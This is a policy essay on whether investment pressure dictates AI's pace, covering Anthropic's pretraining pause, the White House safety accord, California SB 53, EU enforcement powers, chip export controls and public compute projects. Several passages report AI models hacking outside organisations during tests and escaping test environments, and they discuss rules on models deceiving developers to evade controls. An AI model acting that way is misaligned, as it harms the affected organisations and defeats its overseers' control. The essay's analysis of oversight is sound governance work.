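Defenders of the capital argument can also point to Anthropic's speed. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. Olle Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near a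 cliff, and he thinks the new measures amount to slowing down to 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Outsiders also have trouble telling a real delay from an ordinary gap between projects. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for the later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The transfer of more than 100 people is harder to explain as an ordinary gap, because those people would otherwise have been building the next product.

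The delay therefore counts against the claim that market demand inevitably sets the pace, but it lasted only weeks. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. A company with a lead of a few months cannot provide that time by pausing on its own, because its American rivals would pass it within the first year. Chinese developers, which he estimates are usually six to twelve months behind, would probably catch up too.

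## Whether governments can bind AI companies and the inputs they need

No company can stop for a year or two by itself, but a government could order every company in its territory to stop at the same time. The fifth premise of the capital argument is that governments hesitate to do this because jobs, growth and tax revenue depend on AI investment. If the premise is right, the places with the most AI investment should have the weakest AI laws, and the laws they pass should cost companies little.

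### What the American economy would lose

The United States spends about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, roughly 2.5 per cent of its GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the boom's effects. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra money pays for imports, which do not count towards American GDP. The remaining quarter is about 0.3 per cent of GDP, and Furman estimates with the model that building data centres has raised GDP by nearly the same amount. He also estimates that it has lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points, or perhaps 170,000 people.

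Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend, bring the total effect to 0.6 per cent of GDP and 0.3 percentage points of unemployment. In the model, if both the building and the share gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, far short of a recession.

These losses seem too small to let investors block American policy. They may be underestimates, because Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses and has trouble representing the financial system. That weakness matters because the boom relies increasingly on debt. But Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find that AI's effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far.

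In Lindblom's theory, lost investment leads to lost jobs and then lost votes, but this happens more slowly when other employers want to hire. The boom arrived when the United States was already close to full employment, so it pushed up interest rates and made other investment, such as housing, more expensive. If data-centre spending fell, lower interest rates would probably revive some of that investment.

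The stock market depends more heavily on a few companies. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Their shares can fall the day a government announces a rule, while the rule's benefits may take years to appear and may be invisible if it prevents an accident.

The economy may also come to depend more on AI investment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that current American plans imply about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the investment booms in canals, railways or telecommunications. A strict law would then threaten more jobs and loans than it would today, so a government that delays may find it harder to pass one.

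AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 and opposes candidates who favour strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Structural power, which comes from legislators' fear of losing investment, is supposed to work without lobbying, so these donations are evidence of a different kind of influence. They also suggest that structural power has limits, because companies that could rely on it would have little reason to pay for campaigns.

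### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a clearer example of a government holding back. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the accord, a short agreement about preventing such failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls that each developer should establish.

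1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, and prevent it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

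The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirements and gives no public body the power to block a model. It also doesn't limit the pace of development, as Gan noted. The auditor's findings go to the company's own directors, so a laboratory whose model helps cybercriminals would still decide when it had fixed the problem, and its directors would face the same commercial pressure as before.

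*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies that signed already followed several of the recommended practices. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord's text mentions possible "laws or regulations" later, so it does not rule out stricter rules.

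The White House had already chosen a voluntary approach in August, when it reviewed a testing framework with the leading developers. Companies may submit a model for government tests up to 30 days before release. The White House has not published the framework, and Nolan (2026) reports that critics worry this secrecy gives some companies a head start.

As the fifth premise predicts, the country with the most AI investment responded to serious failures by asking companies to police themselves. But the accord does not show why it did so. Basu writes that Trump, who has long resisted new AI rules, treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A president with those views might have signed the same document even if data centres employed nobody.

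### The government as a customer

A government can also influence companies by choosing what to buy. The American government tried this when it told federal agencies to stop using Claude after its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and by May its annualized revenue was more than 200 times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract at stake.

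The dispute suggests that the state has little leverage as a buyer when a company has many other customers. It would have more if it also made its contractors avoid the company's models, or if it bought products that few others wanted. Public control does not always mean more caution. In this case the government wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use the model, though a different government could use its purchases to reward careful developers.

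### American laws that require disclosure

California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so it has more to lose than any other American state. It still passed a binding law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

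These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon. They must also summarise their risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" a release, so a company can publish the summary and start selling the model on the same day, without waiting for an official to read it. The law can make a company reveal that a profitable model is dangerous, but it gives no agency the power to stop or delay its release.

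The law goes further than disclosure by requiring a large developer to comply with its own published plan, so a promise not to release a model without certain safeguards becomes a legal duty. But the company can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause training, and nothing in this part of the law would have prevented that.

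The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An incident like the one in July, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test and entered another company's computers, might therefore not count if nobody was hurt.

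The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. It would probably worry more about bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses its own reports as evidence.

Steptoe, another law firm, notes that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some models. The final law omitted both. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents. Block expected this kind of outcome, in which public pressure produces a law that officials design to disturb investors as little as possible.

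New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override such laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would do so for three years. The article also reports that one safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about advanced AI. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the November elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect them to end the patchwork of state laws.

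A compulsory federal test would not necessarily delay a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would send every frontier model to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. Suppose each test takes six weeks, the deadline is eight weeks, and CAISI has one testing team. If three companies submitted models in the same week, the team would finish only one test in time, and the other two models could be released before their tests were finished. The strength of such a law therefore depends partly on the agency's budget, which legislators can cut without repealing the law.

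### What the European Union can stop

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. Under Article 93, the European Commission may "request" that a company reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

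The EU can take a profitable model off its market, a power that neither the White House accord nor California's law provides. But developers do not need the European Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission would usually act after sales had begun. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the first tool of choice, with compulsion available if they fail.

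According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For a fast-growing company, the previous year's turnover can be much lower than its current turnover. Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion in November 2025, so the maximum fine in 2026 would be less than $270 million. The company earned that much in a day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. A fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion, but even that might cost the company less than a long delay to its main product. A company that openly defied a recall might lose more revenue from cautious business customers than it would pay in fines.

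In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first test of these powers, an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and made formal requests. The Commission has asked leading developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

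*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. A larger obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the escapes, while people close to the case say the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the EU can govern the models that companies sell there but has little control over dangerous models that they keep for internal use, including those that help build the next generation.

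Investigations may also take longer than a model stays current. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the Act with the EU's law on large online platforms, which took effect in 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X in December 2025, two years after the case opened. The AI Office also has too few staff for its task, and Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

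The EU's stricter law is consistent with the fifth premise. None of the five developers described earlier is European, so the EU has fewer jobs and less tax revenue to lose by offending them. Governments that depend less on the developers seem to regulate them more strictly. The EU can withdraw models, California requires disclosure, and the federal government asks for voluntary controls. Three cases cannot establish a rule, though, and the EU also regulates food, chemicals and privacy more strictly than the United States does.

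The EU also wants AI investment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but it did not propose changing the date when its powers over general-purpose models take effect. Companies have some leverage because they can refuse to release products in Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a model there because of uncertainty about the rules. Withholding a model costs the company sales and leaves Europeans without the product, so it is most effective when European businesses badly want the model.

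### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Frontier AI developers depend on investors to fund the compute they need, but compute also gives governments something physical to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains this and identifies four properties of AI chips that are useful for regulation.

Governments can detect large numbers of chips, because the chips need big buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. They can also keep chips from someone, whereas anyone can copy a published model at almost no cost. Officials can count chips and estimate how much computation they can do. Few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features.

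Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the supply chain for AI chips with that for nuclear technology. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of equipment covered by the international nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59.

Counting chips is a much better way to identify who could train a frontier model than to detect when an established developer is training one. In practice, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, which would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each and use some 40 megawatts of power. A new company could hardly assemble all this unnoticed. But the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was already using could do the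 same work in less than two days.

The main forms of input regulation use these properties in different ways.

| Lever | Who holds it | How developers can evade it | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Legislatures and AI regulators | More efficient training, or copying a stronger model's outputs | Dangerous models below the threshold |
| Export controls | The United States and a few allies | Smuggling, or renting chips in another country | Companies at home, and models already published |
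| Permits for land and power | Local governments, voters, utilities and their regulators | Building elsewhere, or generating power on site | Existing data centres, and how anyone uses the chips |

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold only determines which models are subject to other rules, such as California's duty to publish a risk assessment. Belfield explains that governments would prefer to base rules on what a model can do, but developers often discover this only after training it, whereas they can estimate the compute beforehand. A threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it.

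Efficient training methods can keep a capable model below a regulatory compute threshold. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 performs far better but falls below it, at about 3.3 × 10^24. That figure comes from a common estimate of training compute, which multiplies six operations by the 37 billion parameters V3 uses at a time and the 14.8 trillion tokens in its training data. The Commission can add models below the threshold individually, but it must first find out which ones warrant attention.

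If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of four each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in two years. A fixed threshold would then no longer cover some models with abilities it once covered. Lowering the threshold would solve this but would also cover many more developers, some of them small or in universities. California has told its Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

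Training compute also doesn't measure some sources of a model's ability. A developer can make a model more capable by giving it more time to reason before it answers, or by training it on a stronger model's outputs. California adds the compute for later training to the original total, so a company cannot escape the law by splitting one large run into several stages.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, stopping many sales that both Nvidia and Chinese companies wanted to make. In the first half of 2025, new restrictions on one chip, the H20, left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. This is strong evidence that market demand does not inescapably determine the course of AI, because a government changed who could obtain the main input to frontier development and accepted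 a large cost to one of its most valuable companies.

The chip export controls are weaker evidence about other kinds of public control. Rivalry with China gave officials a motive they lack when regulating American developers, which fits Block's view that governments overrule investors most readily in a conflict. The government has also loosened the controls in response to demand. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. This gave the government a financial interest in sales it had previously blocked for security reasons.

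Smuggling is one way around the controls. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,300 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3 but fewer than a fifth of the number in the 100-day example. Smugglers can more easily supply a developer trying to catch up than one trying to lead.

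A developer can also rent chips that it could not legally import. A Chinese company might send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and bring the parameters home. To stop this, a government would have to make cloud companies identify their customers and report large training runs. Belfield proposes such reports, along with technical checks that show whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing.

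Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but they remain only months behind on average. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows that a Chinese company can still train a very large model and publish it worldwide. Chip restrictions cannot withdraw a model's parameters once they are published, although running the model for millions of users still requires many chips.

### Permits and the contest for data centres

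Power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matter as much to AI's expansion as better chips and models, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. This gives local authorities unusual influence. A county board cannot regulate a frontier model, but it may be able to refuse land for the data centre, and a utility or grid operator can delay the centre's connection to the grid.

Lindblom's theory suggests that local governments would be especially timid with companies, because a company can move to the next county more easily than to another country. Suppose two counties compete for a data centre that would cost the winner's residents $20 million a year in noise, water use and higher electricity bills. If one county asks the company for $50 million a year in tax, the other can ask for $40 million and win. They have reason to keep undercutting each other until the tax barely covers the residents' costs.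 A state government could prevent this by setting a minimum tax for all its counties, but companies might then play one state against another.

On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These burdens fall on nearby residents, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. A finished data centre also employs few people for its size, so a company's threat to build elsewhere is less persuasive than a carmaker's.

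These votes are good evidence that dependence on investment does not always silence the public. They do not represent every community, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already strong. Officials may also remain more willing than voters to attract data centres, since officials have to find the tax revenue.

How much refusals affect AI depends on how many other sites are available. Suppose 100 places could host a large data centre and companies need 30 of them. Refusals would reduce the total built only once more than 70 places had refused. Earlier refusals would change where companies build, and could push them towards sites with weaker grids or higher costs. Companies could also move abroad. They could install gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they would still need permission for the buildings and the turbines' emissions.

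### Can input rules steer the technology?

A limit on chips or electricity changes how much AI work companies can do and where they do it, but does not determine what they build. County voters, for example, can keep out a data centre, but they cannot decide whether its chips are used to help doctors or to train a chatbot to flatter people.

A rule that caused a general shortage of compute would slow the industry, but it might also strengthen the market's influence over what companies build. Suppose a developer has enough compute for three services. An hour on its chips earns $5 from a coding agent, $3 from an entertainment app and $1 from an assistant for people claiming benefits. If the rule cuts its compute by a third, the developer will probably drop the benefits assistant first. University researchers could also lose access if the price of renting chips rises.

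Governments can use rules on inputs to steer AI development if they attach conditions to access. Belfield proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. A regulator could then require a risk assessment before a frontier training run, and eventually approve or refuse the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. It could also require independent tests before release. Companies would find the threat of losing access to chips much harder to ignore than a $1 million penalty.

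A regulator could steer AI development by setting conditions for companies and using its control of chips to enforce them. It would still have to decide what counts as a safe model or a worthwhile purpose, and it would need to know how companies use their chips. A rule that reserved part of every company's compute for safety research, for example, would require inspectors to distinguish that research from ordinary product development. The two can look alike, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. Checking only whether chips are busy would not be enough to enforce such a rule.

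Conditions on chip imports could also reduce competition between countries. Belfield suggests an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import advanced chips only if they supervised frontier AI to a common standard. A developer that moved abroad to escape one country's rules would then face similar rules or be unable to get advanced chips. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and they would need the support of the United States, whose companies have the most to lose.

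## What public compute and public laboratories would have to overcome

A government can pay for computing power itself and decide who uses it, without waiting for an international agreement on chips. Several governments already do this, though on a much smaller scale than the leading companies. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares the programmes of nine governments, counting the EU as one, and finds four types of public provision.

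| Type | What the government does | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Obtains computing time or models from private companies | The American research resource, IndiaAI | The government depends on its suppliers and learns little |
| Networked collaboration | Funds universities and institutes, which make the technical decisions | New York's Empire AI, Canada's AI institutes | Networks struggle to match companies' scale |
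| State-corporate fusion | Invests in companies and influences what they do | China, the United Arab Emirates | Outsiders cannot easily tell public benefit from private gain |
| Public option | Owns and runs a service alongside private ones | Japan's ABCI computing cloud | It needs skilled staff and steady funding for years |

### Borrowed chips, university machines and a Swiss model

The United States mainly outsources its public compute. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Researchers apply to it for computing time, data and models, most of which companies donate. By 2025 the pilot had served more than 400 research teams, with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National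 AI Research Resource Operations Center*.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run it (Bruch, 2026). NSF says the new centre will operate a national portal and coordinate the organisations that supply the resources. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the award cannot pay for new machines, so the programme's capacity still depends on what its partners provide. In August NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional computing hubs, about as much as Anthropic spends on computing in a day.

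India pays companies for access to chips instead of asking for donations. Ten bidders offered more than 18,000 chips, which they continue to own and rent out at a discount for three years. Critics worry that the government will get old chips because it turns to the cheapest bidders first.

Britain has built public compute through its universities. The first phase of its AI Research Resource cost about £300 million and produced two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI, the larger, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. In 2025 the government promised to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. That would bring it to about 110,000 H100-equivalents, a sixteenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

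Switzerland's Apertus is one of the most ambitious models from a public laboratory. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. The developers published the parameters, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which excludes websites whose owners had objected to AI training.

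On general tests of language and knowledge, the larger version performed about as well as a model of the same size that Meta had released 14 months earlier. It was weaker at mathematics and programming, and well behind the frontier.

Too little compute only partly explains Apertus's weaker performance. Its training run took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V3, a much stronger model released nine months earlier. The Swiss team spread its training over many more languages, used a less efficient design and did less of the later training that makes a model good at mathematics and code. Some of these were deliberate choices for the public good, and others probably reflect a smaller, less experienced team. The run would have cost about $9 million at $2 an hour per chip, and OpenAI's chips could have done the same computation in under three hours.

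### What €30 billion buys

In July 2026 the European Union invited bids for a much larger project, to build up to seven "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that they would more than double the capacity of the EU's present network of 19 AI data centres. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion.

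DW (2026) converts the €30 billion total to $34 billion. At roughly $40 billion per gigawatt, that buys 0.85 gigawatts, or about 0.12 gigawatts per site. OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the world spends $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, as Epoch AI assumes, that will be $34 billion every 12 days.

The plan looks better when measured in chips. If each new chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, 700,000 of them equal 1.75 million H100s, almost exactly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to start operating within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so Europe would reach that level in 2028. By then OpenAI hopes to have more than ten gigawatts. Many companies, universities and public bodies would also share the European capacity, while OpenAI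 can devote its chips to a few models.

Most of the public money for the EU's AI gigafactories is still uncertain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU has committed only about €1 billion. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) explains that member states must at least match this sum, and that another €4 billion from the EU depends on a budget it has yet to adopt.

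The EU will also promise to buy computing time once the sites are running, rather than build or own them, so private owners have to raise the money first. Its purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. If a site cost €4.5 billion, including €3 billion for that equipment, the EU could commit €510 million, and member states might match it. With matching funds, public bodies would control about a third of the computing time if their share of it equalled their share of the equipment's cost, and the owners would have to sell the rest.

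Bidders must therefore show that they have customers. According to Open Future, the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" and lets large foreign cloud companies be major customers, partly exempt from the rules meant to keep the sites under European control. Bidders that rely on a few big customers need a plan to find others over time. Even so, a programme meant to make Europe less dependent on American companies may need those companies' money to get started. The gigafactories are large-scale outsourced provision, and the third premise of the capital argument, that those who supply the money expect a return, applies to most of their funding.

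Investors have moved slowly. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the EU had received no bids for its AI gigafactories and was moving the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the EU has since extended the deadline for one of the two project categories to 30 December. Bidders on large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids does not prove a lack of interest. Spain's government has formed a consortium with Banco Santander, Telefónica and others, and Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three other companies are preparing a bid.

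### The same chips and dearer electricity

Public laboratories mostly buy their chips from the companies that supply the frontier developers. Alps and Isambard-AI both use Nvidia chips. The EU has signed letters of intent with the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the gigafactories get hardware. The EU relies on other countries for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website.

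This gives the United States leverage, since it has already restricted chip exports to China and could threaten other countries with the same. It also means a public buyer has to compete with companies that order far more chips. Britain tried to reduce its dependence on Nvidia by choosing Intel chips for Dawn, partly because Intel's software also runs on other manufacturers' chips. That makes it easier to change supplier later, though Intel is American too.

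Dependence on a chip supplier limits a public laboratory's capacity and security more than its choice of what to build. Nvidia, for example, can raise its prices or deliver late, but it has no say in whether Swiss scientists train a model in Romansh.

Electricity can cost two to three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China, according to the European Commission report that McNeil cites. But energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of developing a model in the study by Cottier and colleagues, so tripling its price would raise the total by 4 to 12 per cent. Getting a large grid connection quickly is probably harder than paying for the electricity. A public laboratory that mainly trains models has some freedom over where to put its computers, because training can take place far from users. New York put Empire AI's computers in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful, and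 China is steering data centres towards its thinly populated west.

### Pay, running costs and changes of government

Frontier researchers can earn far more at a company than any public pay scale allows. Salaries are a small part of a frontier budget. A laboratory that paid 300 researchers $1 million each would spend $300 million a year, little more than 1 per cent of the roughly $25 billion that OpenAI may spend on research and training compute in 2026. The harder problem is political, since few ministers would want to defend paying a public employee several times as much as the prime minister. A government could avoid public pay scales by setting up a company. Some good researchers will also accept lower pay in return for freedom to publish, but they still want enough chips to do interesting work.

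Inference, unlike training, costs money for as long as people use the model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that research funders sometimes pay for training but rarely for inference. If 20 million people each had two conversations a day with a public assistant, at one cent per conversation, inference would cost $146 million a year, about 16 times the estimated cost of Apertus's training run.

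New users bring a company revenue, but a public laboratory with a fixed grant has to pay for every conversation out of that grant. If its assistant became popular, the laboratory would have to limit use, ask for a larger grant or charge users. Charging what the service costs to run would solve the financial problem, but the laboratory would then depend on paying customers, though not on profit.

Public budgets can change with every election. Britain's new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects in August 2024, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, then promised up to £750 million for the Edinburgh machine the following June. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the US government promised $5 billion for AI in science while overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027.

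These interruptions do more damage in AI than in slower fields. If chips lose 28 per cent of their value each year, a machine has lost about 40 per cent after 18 months and more than 80 per cent after five years. A government that pays for one supercomputer and then waits for the next political opportunity to buy another will have an outdated laboratory most of the time. Staying near the frontier would require new machines every year or two, and so a commitment that outlasts a single parliament. Governments make such commitments for submarines and particle accelerators, so a lack of political will is as much an obstacle as the budget process.

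Political will was lacking when OpenAI was small. Altman said in 2021 that the company had sought public funding before it turned to investors, and that "there was no interest."

### Models that nobody uses

A public model has little influence on private ones if people don't use it. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes scattered publicly funded models that hardly anyone uses. According to the paper, national laboratories have powerful computers but lack product skills and money for risky ventures, and they worry greatly about legal risks such as copyright. Private companies outside the United States and China have also struggled to attract users. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world's consumer chatbot market, while the assistant from the French company Mistral had less than 4 per cent of the market in France.

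Openness alone does not attract users. According to Tan and colleagues, in May 2025 developers were downloading one of Meta's small open-weight models about 6 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but an Olmo model of similar size from the nonprofit Allen Institute only 29,000 times. Downloads are a crude measure, because a researcher who studies one copy for a year counts once, while an automated system may fetch a model every day. Still, a 200-fold difference is too large to dismiss.

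A government has the advantage here of being able to be its own customer. Schools, tax offices and hospitals could use a public model even if consumers preferred ChatGPT. Requiring them to use it would guarantee demand, but it would also remove the laboratory's main reason to make the model good. A fairer arrangement would let each institution choose and would count the public model's privacy and openness in its favour.

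### Two proposals for pooling resources

*Airbus for AI* proposes that countries such as Canada, Japan, Germany and Switzerland combine their existing AI efforts, much as European countries did to build aircraft. France and Germany created Airbus, and Britain and Spain later joined, because none of them could compete with Boeing alone.

1. Each country picks a national partner, which may be a company such as Mistral or a public laboratory.
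2. A joint company trains the large models, shares computing power and expertise, and sells access under one brand.
3. The national partners adapt the models to local languages and laws, and run them in local data centres, as national airlines fly planes that Airbus built.

Tan and colleagues advise starting with about four laboratories and improving existing open models before training a frontier model, which they expect to cost around $2 billion. They think ten people could build a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing time, though this estimate covers only a demonstration. Joshua Tan, the lead author, also campaigns for public AI with the Public AI Network.

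Pooling prevents ten countries from paying for ten similar models, but the gain in ability is modest. One estimate is that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. At that rate, ten countries that combined equal budgets could build a model with an error rate about 30 per cent lower than each could achieve alone. If each contributed $500 million a year, the joint company would have $5 billion, a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. That might be enough to build a good model, but probably not a leading one.

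The proposal also reintroduces market demand. Tan and colleagues want managers to follow customers' needs rather than political favour, and they want the company to close if it fails to grow. They have good reason to fear politics, since member governments would each want jobs at home. They cite the infighting at Gaia-X, a European cloud project, and the disagreements over money that delayed the Galileo satellite system. But a company that has to win customers from OpenAI must build much of what OpenAI builds, even if its public owners accept lower profits, publish more and insist on certain safeguards.

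Belfield proposes a partnership that would include the United States, its allies and the leading companies. It would begin with a pilot, expand if that succeeded, then absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with rival countries. Training would take place at a few highly secure sites. Belfield expected in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 might use five gigawatts and require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could afford. He says the case for the partnership would be much weaker if progress came to depend less on scale.

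| Obstacle | Airbus for AI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from foreign suppliers | Remains, though a larger buyer can bargain harder | Mostly disappears while the United States takes part |
| Power and sites | Eases, since members can choose the best locations | Eases in the same way, but the project needs far more power |
| Researchers' pay | Eases if the company pays market salaries | Eases if companies bring their staff |
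| Inference costs | Customers pay | Customers or governments pay |
| Unstable budgets | Remains until sales cover the costs | Remains, with much larger sums at stake |
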